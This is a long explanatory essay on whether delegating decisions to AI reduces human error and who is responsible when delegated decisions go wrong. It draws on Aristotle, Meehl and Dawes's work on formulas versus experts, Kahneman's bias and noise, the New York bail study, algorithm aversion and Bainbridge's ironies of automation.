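# Whether AI reduces human error, and who is responsible for errors once decisions are delegated to it

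## What counts as an error, a delegated decision and being responsible

Delegating to AI means letting an AI system advise on, draft or make a decision that a person would otherwise make. Banks do it with loan applications, employers with job applicants, and hospitals with scans. Part of the appeal is that people misjudge things, and a machine that never tires might misjudge them less often. Some critics reply that delegation only moves the errors somewhere else. Others hold that much of what goes wrong in human affairs is folly, which greater accuracy would not reduce. Folly here means a failing of judgement, or of concern for truth and one's own ends, that can persist in clever and well-informed people. When a delegated decision goes wrong, it is often hard to say who should be held responsible.

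Suppose an emergency doctor near the end of a night shift sees a patient who has a headache after a fall, and orders a CT scan of the head to look for bleeding. The hospital has a tool that highlights suspect regions on such scans and gives a probability of haemorrhage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind as a worked example. The score comes back low. The doctor reads it and, without opening the images, sends the patient home with an undetected haemorrhage.

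### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Harm to a patient does not prove that anyone made a bad decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) call the difference between a good decision and a good outcome basic to decision analysis, and quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". It should be judged by the stakes and the odds at the time it was made.

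Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing a bleed is 1,000 times as bad as the cost and trouble of a second look at the scan. A second look is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 1,000. If the chance was 1 in 5,000, based on all the evidence the doctor could get, sending the patient home was sound, and the patient who bled was unlucky. If the chance was 1 in 50 on that evidence, sending the patient home was an error, and just as much an error in the 49 cases out of 50 where the patient turns out to be fine.

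Aristotle made much the same distinction in the fourth century BC. Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* calls harm a misfortune if it happens contrary to reasonable expectation, and a mistake if it could reasonably have been expected but involves no vice.

Outcomes are still evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew may fairly suspect, after a disaster, that the risk was visible beforehand. People can also learn the odds from a run of similar cases. A hospital can learn far more about its tool from the record of ten thousand scans than from one missed bleed.

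People do not use the word "error" consistently, even within one profession. Elder, Pallerla and Regan (2006), in *What do family physicians consider an error?*, found 25 different definitions in the medical literature. The most common derives from the psychologist James Reason and covers both failing to carry out a plan as intended and using a wrong plan. Some others require harm, or at least the possibility of it. One depends on whether skilled peers would have judged the act wrong at the time, regardless of the outcome. That approach is best for comparing people with machines because it keeps luck from affecting what counts as an error. So an error is a judgement or action that misses the truth or the decider's own goal, given what the decider could have known at the time. This includes information the decider could have checked but didn't, as when the doctor did not know what the images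 showed but could have opened them with a click.

### Slips, mistakes and failures to pursue one's own ends

Errors also differ in their causes, and so in what would prevent them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes between slips, lapses and mistakes at work. A slip is an action the person did not intend, as when the doctor means to order a second scan but clicks the wrong box. A lapse is a forgotten step. A mistake is a wrong action that the person intended and believed to be right. HSE advises that training will not eliminate slips and lapses, though better design can make them rarer, and that good training is the main protection against mistakes.

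HSE classes deliberate departures from procedure separately, as violations, and notes that most are well-meant attempts to get the job done. If the hospital requires doctors to look at every scan and this doctor didn't look because forty people were waiting, she committed a violation. Skipping the scan was also an error if her main aim was to keep her patients safe and the shortcut served that aim badly.

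A person can also fail without holding a false belief. In *Nicomachean Ethics* III, Aristotle describes the incontinent man, who acts from appetite and against what he has chosen after deliberation. Our doctor might know that she should open the images and want her patient to be well, yet go for a coffee instead. A more accurate tool would make this lapse less likely to harm a patient, since fewer of the unread scans would contain a bleed, but it would not correct the lapse itself, because she was not misinformed.

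*Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, which sets out Reason's scheme, includes among mistakes failures in selecting an objective as well as failures in finding the means to it. A doctor who has come to treat shortening the queue as the aim may pursue it with great skill and still be mistaken about the objective. Aristotle thought that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. A machine likewise works towards whatever objective its designers have built in, so the choice of that objective is an obvious place to look for human error.

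### Three degrees of delegation

Aristotle remarked that we call in others on important questions when we distrust our own ability to decide. When we call in an AI, the question is how much of the decision we hand over. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions a system may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. Both come in degrees, but three points along the scale are enough for most purposes.

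At the lowest the machine gives advice. The tool produces a score and the doctor decides. At the next the machine acts under oversight, an arrangement in which a person can review, correct or stop what it does. The tool might move suspect scans to the front of the queue by itself while a radiologist watches the list and can reorder it. The last is full handover, in which the machine acts and no person reviews each decision: patients with low scores go home without a doctor reading the scan. (Gaube and colleagues use "handover" for the reverse event, a person taking over from a failing machine.)

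People can still oversee a system after decisions are fully handed over to it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers, for example, track the results over weeks and retrain the system when its performance drifts. A hospital that kept only systemic oversight would catch a pattern of missed bleeds, but too late to help the patients whose bleeds were missed.

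The official degree of delegation can also differ from the real one. A doctor who accepts every score without checking it has in practice delegated the decision, whatever the hospital's protocol says. People delegate even more to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that users delegate both the execution of a task and considerable authority over how to carry it out.

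How much it is sensible to delegate depends on the task. The relevant features that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list in *Intelligent AI Delegation* include how easily the result can be verified and whether it can be undone. An email, for example, can be changed until it is sent. By that measure, giving a low score that leads to another look is fairly safe to delegate, but deciding on a discharge is much less safe.

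Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define intelligent delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. This is natural enough when the delegate is a colleague, but applied to a machine it assumes that responsibility can be transferred, which is one of the main points in dispute. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, reject any talk of transferring moral responsibility to an AI system, and warn that people and companies could use such talk to escape their own responsibility. It seems better to say that delegation transfers authority, and to leave open what happens to responsibility.

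### Where people can still err

Handing a decision to a machine removes a person from one point in a process that has people all along it.

Someone chooses the goal an AI system is given. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a system can do well by the stated measure but miss the real aim when its designers give it an imperfect or incomplete objective. Suppose that 2 in every 100 scans show a bleed and the designers reward simple accuracy. A tool that marks every scan as clear would be right 98% of the time but medically useless, because it would miss every bleed.

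People gather and label the data an AI tool learns from, and if the radiologists who labelled the training scans overlooked faint bleeds, the tool will learn to miss them too. Designers make further choices, such as the score at which the display turns from green to red, or whether the screen shows the tool's uncertainty. A hospital may then use a tool developed on adults to assess children, or assign nobody to check whether its performance has dropped since the scanners changed. Porter and colleagues include decisions about system approval and acceptable risk among the human acts that somebody may have to answer for.

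Errors of goal, data, design and deployment can occur at all three degrees of delegation. They matter more with full handover, because no one checks the output before it affects the patient.

How people read the AI's output depends on how much is delegated. Under advice, a doctor reads every output and can misread any of them. One cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as over-reliance on automated outputs combined with a tendency to discount contrary information. It can lead to an omission error, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as our doctor did, or a commission error, where a person acts on wrong machine advice, for instance by operating on a healthy patient. People can also override a correct output. Under oversight, the overseer can misread outputs and may be watching many cases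 at once. Under full handover, nobody reads individual outputs, so people no longer misread them or catch the machine's errors by reading them. Whoever is in charge of the system still reads totals and trends.

So it is a mistake to count only what happens at the bedside. HSE tells accident investigators to find out why a person failed rather than stop at "operator error", and the same advice applies when the operator is software.

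### Senses of being responsible

The question "Who is responsible?" has at least five meanings, and their answers can differ. Porter and colleagues base their account on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The plainest sense of "responsible" is causal. For Porter and colleagues, something is causally responsible if it is a cause of the event, even if it is not the only or the main one. They suggest that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The low score, the unopened images and the lack of a second reader together suffice for the patient to go home untreated. Without the low score, the other conditions would not suffice, because a high score would have led the doctor to open the images. The tool is therefore a cause. By the same test, so are the doctor's decision not to look and the hospital's decision to do without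 a second reader.

Moral blame requires more than causing harm. No one blames an earthquake for the deaths it causes. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, which they call the dominant view in philosophy. Their own reason is that these systems do not act voluntarily, since they cannot choose to do otherwise. They mark a machine's "decisions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from a person's.

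Accountability, in the sense of a duty to explain, is different from blame and often comes before it. The hospital can owe the patient's family an account of what happened even if every member of staff behaved reasonably. Others use the word differently. Porter and colleagues use "accountability" to mean deserving resentment or punishment, and they treat the fairness of asking people for their reasons as part of a separate idea, an actor's authorship of what happened.

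Responsibility can also mean a forward-looking duty to prevent harm, which attaches to a role and exists before anything has gone wrong. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports that the Edinburgh Declaration on responsibility for AI frames this as the question of whose duty it was, or is, to do something. A clinical safety officer, for example, has such a duty towards next month's patients. Porter and colleagues add that whoever assigns a duty should make sure the person can perform it, and give as a counterexample the expectation that a driver will instantly take over an automated vehicle.

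Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm or, in criminal law, exposure to punishment. It can exist without moral blame, as when an employer who has done nothing wrong may have to pay for an employee's negligence. *What's my role?* (2024) holds that such vicarious responsibility does not require the person who bears it to have helped cause the harm, whereas Porter and colleagues make causation a general condition of liability. These views are perhaps compatible, since the employee must still have caused the harm.

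### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the person must have had enough control over the action and been suitably aware of what she was doing. Both conditions go back to Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle asks which actions deserve praise and blame and which deserve pardon or pity. He argues that compulsion and ignorance make an act involuntary.

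Aristotle defines compulsion narrowly, as cases where the origin of the act lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Pressure alone does not qualify. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm does something no one would want to do for its own sake, but he chooses it at that moment, so Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary. He allows pardon when the pressure is more than human nature can stand. A crowded waiting room is unlikely to meet that standard. A hospital rule that forbade doctors to depart from the score might come closer to removing their control.

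Aristotle excuses people who act in ignorance of particular circumstances, such as what they are doing or to whom. One of his examples could be a modern medical case, in which someone gives a man a draught to save him and it kills him. He does not excuse ignorance of what one ought to do, or ignorance that comes from carelessness, because the careless person could have taken care. He notes that lawgivers doubled the penalties for offences committed when drunk.

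Our doctor did not know that the score was wrong. Whether that excuses her depends on whether she is to blame for not knowing, and philosophers today disagree about when people are to blame for their ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a man who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. He had thrown away the instruction booklet unread. One group, following Michael Zimmerman, argues that blame requires awareness. Because people cannot choose their beliefs directly, they say, culpable ignorance must come from some earlier act, such as throwing away the booklet. But the man is to blame for that act only if he was aware at the time that it was wrong and where it might lead. If he was not, they look for a still earlier act, and he is blameless unless they find one he knew was wrong. This reasoning could excuse a great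 many people. Opponents answer that it is enough for blame if the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or had the relevant knowledge but failed to recall it, like a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy.

The choice between these views matters a great deal once a machine is involved. On the strict view, a doctor who never considered how the tool might fail escapes blame, and so does a manufacturer who never thought to test it on faint bleeds. On the looser view, either might be at fault. Aristotle's remarks on carelessness favour the looser view, which also fits better with ordinary professional life, where not having read the manual is a weak defence.

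Delegation makes both conditions harder to meet. Gaube and colleagues require an overseer to understand enough to recognise when action is needed and to have the power to take it, which is nearly Aristotle's pair. An overseer who lacks either cannot do the job, and so has a fair excuse for not doing it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means. If everyone else involved has a similar excuse, the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly ought to answer but no one fairly can.

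Who is responsible for errors may also affect how many occur. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a human operator who expects to answer for an action has a reason to be careful before acting. When an autonomous system acts, the people around it have that expectation, but they are outside the process that selected the action. The case for delegating decisions to AI therefore depends on whether the total number of errors falls and whether anyone still answers for those that remain. That total includes errors by the people who set the goal, gather the data, design and deploy the system, and read its output, as well as those by the person at the end.

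## The case that machines correct human judgement

People who expect delegation to reduce total errors draw much of their evidence from research that predates modern AI and often tested sums a clerk could do on paper. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders who had been paroled from Illinois prisons. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists had made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count gave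 a prediction for everyone.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person, not necessarily a doctor, thinks over the facts of a case and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure combines the facts. The statistical method did at least as well in every study. One study compared college counsellors with an equation for predicting first-year grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

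Forty years later, Grove and Meehl reported a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were roughly equal in 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8. A method counted as more accurate only if the difference was at least as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula never had more information than the clinician, and in most studies it had less. The clinicians' experience and training made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl found nothing obvious that the eight exceptions had in common, and attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

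The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), favours formulas a little less strongly. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Often the two performed about equally well. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less. That seems fair for a routine forecast, but less so where people value being judged by a person.

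### Why crude formulas are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes offered an explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. One of his examples is a study of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors recorded the features they saw in each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a statistician's formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. A review by Kuncel (2013) describes the same pattern across earlier research, in which people collect information effectively but are less good at combining it.

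The formulas Dawes had in mind are linear models, which put each fact on a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes, while an improper one gets its weights some other way. Dawes claimed that the source of the weights hardly affects how well the model predicts. He and Bernard Corrigan tried three kinds of improper weights: weights fitted to human judges' predictions to imitate the judges, random weights that counted each fact in the right direction, and equal weights. The table shows average correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

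| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

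A model that imitates a person's judgements outperforms that person because it applies their own policy consistently. But a model that gives the same facts random weights does about as well as the imitation, so the judges' sense of how much each fact mattered added very little. Their contribution was knowing which facts to look at and whether each was a good or bad sign.

The exact weights matter so little because formulas with different weights can produce similar scores. If X and Y are unrelated facts measured on the same scale, a formula that counts Y double (X + 2Y) and one that counts X double (2X + Y) produce scores with a correlation of 0.80. Finding the best weights also takes a lot of data. Dawes estimated that calculated weights need 15 or 20 past cases for each fact before they do better than equal weights on new cases.

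Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The people predicting grades were graduate students rather than seasoned experts, and the admissions committee's score of 0.19 is based on only 23 applicants. Dawes also reports one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and formulas imitating them were right 72% of the time. But predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine of the officers did better.

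Dawes's most famous formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. In the first data set, 28 of 30 happy couples made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. In a follow-up study, one woman decided to get a divorce after looking at her totals. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's result and warns that couples should be asked about their happiness before they start counting.

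People remain hard to predict, even with a formula. A dean objected to Dawes that the admissions formula had a correlation of only 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee, and that "Twice nothing is nothing." Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so the formula accounted for 16% and the committee for 4%. Dawes replied that 16% is better than 4%, and asked why anyone should assume that the other 84% was predictable. The philosophers Bishop and Trout make one of the strongest versions of the argument, that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to ignore most of the evidence and follow a formula that a bright eight-year-old could calculate.

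### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, made the argument more general in their 2021 book *Noise*. An extract, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, uses the example of teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, which illustrates bias, the average amount by which judgements miss in one direction. Shots that land all over the target illustrate noise, the unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case.

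The two add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses, where a miss is the distance between a judgement and the correct answer. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements, or how far they typically fall from their own average.

Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is $100. Half of a company's underwriters, the employees who set premiums, would charge $107 and the other half $99. Their average is $103, so their bias is $3. Each of them is $4 away from that average, so their noise is $4. Their squared errors are 49 and 1, which average 25, or 3² + 4². If the company replaced the underwriters with a rule that always charges $103, the noise would disappear and the average squared error would fall to 9, a reduction of nearly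 two thirds, even though the bias would be unchanged.

But a rule that always charges $105.50 has a bias of 5.5 and scores 30.25, which is worse than the underwriters even though the rule is perfectly consistent. In this example, a noiseless rule is an improvement only if its bias is below 5. A rule also repeats its bias in every case. The underwriters overcharged some customers and slightly undercharged others, while either rule would overcharge everybody, and there would be no discrepancy between quotes for anyone to notice. Averaging the opinions of many independent underwriters would remove noise just as well as the first rule does, though at far greater expense.

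Kahneman and his co-authors recommend that organisations measure noise with a noise audit, in which people who do the same job independently judge the same realistic case. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman discussed an audit of insurance underwriters. The company's executives had expected the underwriters' judgements to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. Kahneman suspected that noise is often a larger source of error than bias. The economist Mullainathan points to evidence that even the same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next.

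An audit is easy to run because nobody has to know the right answer. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a particular rule would do better. To find that out, the company needs data on outcomes so it can measure the rule's bias.

Kahneman thought rules suited fairly simple judgements. His example was the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborn babies that removes almost all the noise among doctors. For harder judgements, such as sentencing, he instead recommended that people assess each aspect of a case separately and form an overall impression only at the end.

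The equation applies to any decision-maker, including newer kinds of AI, but the claim that machines have no noise was about fixed formulas. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question, and rewording the question can also change the answer. A company that replaced its underwriters with a language model would need to run the noise audit again. Some people still have the same hope for newer AI. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues against outsourcing grave decisions to AI, but describes optimists who regard its present biases and fabrications as growing pains. They expect it to eventually treat people more fairly than people would, and some might think we have a duty to use it.

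### Bail in New York

The best-known modern test concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published a study of about 758,000 defendants in New York City. They trained a program to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, using their age, current charge and criminal record. New York law required judges to consider that risk, and the study's main figures for "crime" count these failures to return.

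The researchers then simulated what would have happened if judges had jailed people in the order of the program's risk scores. With the same number of people in jail, crime in this sense would have fallen by up to 24.7%, or judges could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without crime rising. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) says the program did better because it had less bias than the judges and no noise. The judges did especially badly with the riskiest defendants because they gave too much weight to the current charge. They could release someone with a long record of missed court dates because the latest offence was minor.

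Comparing a program with judges is difficult because the data come from the judges' own decisions. We find out whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this as a general difficulty, since the outcomes available for testing a program's predictions depend on the choices of the people it is being compared with. Suppose that judges jail defendants who behave erratically in the courtroom, and that the files do not mention this behaviour. On paper, the jailed defendants look just like some of those who were released. A program that assumed they were equally safe would underestimate their risk, and the judges would get no credit for noticing the behaviour.

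Kleinberg and his colleagues got round part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since defendants are assigned to judges more or less by chance. If a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100, the program can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and jail the ten it considers riskiest. That leaves 80, the same number that the strict judge released. If fewer of the program's 80 miss their court dates, the program chose better, and nobody had to guess what a jailed person would have done. According to the Blog of the APA, the strictest judges could have jailed as many people as they did and achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime, or kept the same reduction while jailing 48.2% as many people.

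This method can test the program's decisions to jail people whom lenient judges release, but not its decisions to release people whom even lenient judges jail. De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail here, even if the files contain everything the judges knew, because when all judges jail a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from. Both of the study's headline simulations release some people whom the judges jailed, so they depend on the assumption that defendants with similar files behave similarly. The comparison with strict judges is therefore more convincing evidence. All the figures also depend on judges following the program, and real judges often depart from risk scores.

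Not every tool on the market performs this well. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 variables that US courts have consulted for over a million defendants, is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. It proposes replacing COMPAS with a simpler formula that uses rounded weights. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, rightly, it seems, that public agencies should ask for each use whether the machine would do better than the existing human procedure, since neither will be perfect.

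### Turning down a good rule

A formula can improve decisions only if people follow it. Dawes describes one for telling neurosis from psychosis that, as far as he knew, no clinician had ever outperformed. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried it but dropped it because it made obvious errors.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, often their own. Those who had first seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a model's.

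Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported something like the opposite in 2019, and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

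The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail and Logg's generally had not. People may well start by trusting a formula and abandon it after its first visible mistake, which would be an error if its record is still better than theirs. Professional pride probably plays a part too. Kahneman told Nesterak that after US federal sentencing guidelines stopped being mandatory in 2005, noise in sentencing returned to roughly its old level, and the judges were happier.

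Proponents conclude from this that people lose accuracy when they override good rules, but the argument depends on the rule being good. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* examines a setting in which people and a model performed about equally well. People who could tell when the model would help also tended to forecast more accurately, and the researchers warn that overconfidence in algorithms can do harm. People need to see a formula's record to judge how much to trust it.

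### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the classic objection. Suppose a usually reliable formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone can see that the forecast is now worthless, but the formula does not account for broken legs. Our emergency doctor could easily face a similar case, in which the tool gives a low score from the images alone, but the patient's wife mentions that he takes blood thinners, which make a dangerous bleed more likely.

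Proponents accept that a formula can miss an exceptional fact, such as a broken leg, but they answer that people see exceptions too often. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl counted, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, so they could have spotted exceptions. If they had been good at this, they should have beaten the formula, but they lost or tied in 128 of the 136 studies. Dawes adds that making exceptions can be unfair. An admissions committee that admits a low-scoring student for a special talent must turn away someone with a higher score, who might have shown an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked for it.

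This is a good argument against overriding the formula often, but a weaker one against the claim that people should be able to override it at all. An average over ordinary cases is a poor guide to rare ones, and a plain count of correct predictions treats a missed haemorrhage like any other mistake. A clear physical fact that bears directly on the outcome, such as the blood thinners, is also different from a feeling that a patient is special.

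Grove and Meehl consider it an evasion to say that hospitals should use both methods, since somebody still has to decide how to combine the facts about a particular person. It seems more useful to allow overrides and record them. Dawes suggested that clinicians record their own predictions before the outcome is known, so that they would remember their failures as well as their successes. A hospital could use such records to find out whether its doctors' exceptions rested on facts the formula had missed, such as a broken leg, or only on hunches.

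### What the formula has to predict

A formula can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) argues that algorithms have great promise for reducing discrimination, but concedes that discrimination may have tainted the outcome they predict. A program that predicts arrests, for instance, will rate people as riskier if they live where the police make more arrests, whatever crimes they commit. Susienka gives the example of a bank that uses a lending system to limit its losses. The system may do that by refusing many people who would have repaid, and a banker might call it a success.

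The bail study is open to the same objection, since judges may care about violence or racial disparities as well as missed court dates. Kleinberg and his colleagues checked this and found that the program could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. This answers the objection for the aims they could measure.

Dawes faced a related complaint that grades and diagnoses are trivial targets, and that experts might better predict what matters in the long run. He replied that critics had had 25 years to produce an example and had not done so. His reply is a fair argument for using a formula once people have agreed on a target, but it doesn't help them choose one.

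His favourite example shows how the work might be divided. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these caused terrible injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for its bullet. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a police bullet ought to do. They wanted it to stop a person from shooting back, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points, without being asked which bullet they preferred. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. The bullet with the best total score stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

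## The case that delegation moves errors elsewhere

The Denver formula was used once, to settle a single question, and everyone involved could check the arithmetic. Most automated systems run for years, and people set them up, monitor them and take over when they fail. Critics of delegation think that comparing a formula with an expert leaves these people out. They argue that automation removes one kind of error but creates others, made by different people at different times. For example, a pharmacist may stop mistyping doses once software fills them in, but if someone has entered a wrong limit in the software's dose table, patients will get overdoses until somebody notices.

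The weak version of this claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that some of the errors automation removes come back in another form. The strong version is that the returning errors are numerous or serious enough to keep total harm from falling. To show that errors have moved, a study has to compare the same work with and without the machine and find errors with it that people rarely made without it. Automation can also have harmful effects that have not yet caused errors, such as the decline of a skill nobody has needed so far.

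### The ironies of automation

The classic statement of the argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who want to remove the human operator because they consider him unreliable make mistakes too, and Bainbridge thought these mistakes could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She had no figures. She wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some errors get reported more readily than others and it is often unclear where an error began.

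Later cases fill part of this gap. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chose which American patients should get extra care. Its designers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients because they had received less care, so the program underestimated their needs. The designers had worried about racial bias and still missed it. The paper also discusses the Boeing 737 MAX 8, for which Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An operator in such a position may even take the blame for the designers' mistake, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.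 These cases show that a designer's error can do great harm, but not whether such errors are more or less common than the ones automation prevents.

Bainbridge also says that the designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong, and she argues that automation makes both harder.

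Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. When experienced operators adjust a plant, they make few movements and the output rises smoothly to its new level. Novices repeatedly overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again, and he will have to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, since people remember best what they often use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

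The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in within seconds must act on very little information.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators are also asked to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. An operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning as it happens, because it works faster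 and weighs more factors than he can. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which relies on the same judgement the company doubted when it bought the computer.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely get to practise. Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift.

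This argument includes few measurements, and it applies mainly where a person may have to step in quickly. Bainbridge recommended that the system shut itself down if stopping is cheap and safe, but an aircraft in flight cannot do that. The studies she cites also had mixed results. People controlling a single process did better by hand, whereas people in a busy cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot.

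### Relying on a machine too much or too little

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley classified what can go wrong between people and automation. They define "use" as choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse is automating a function without properly considering the people who have to work with it, who are left with whatever tasks weren't automated. Designers and managers are responsible for abuse, which can lead operators to commit the other two errors, misuse and disuse.

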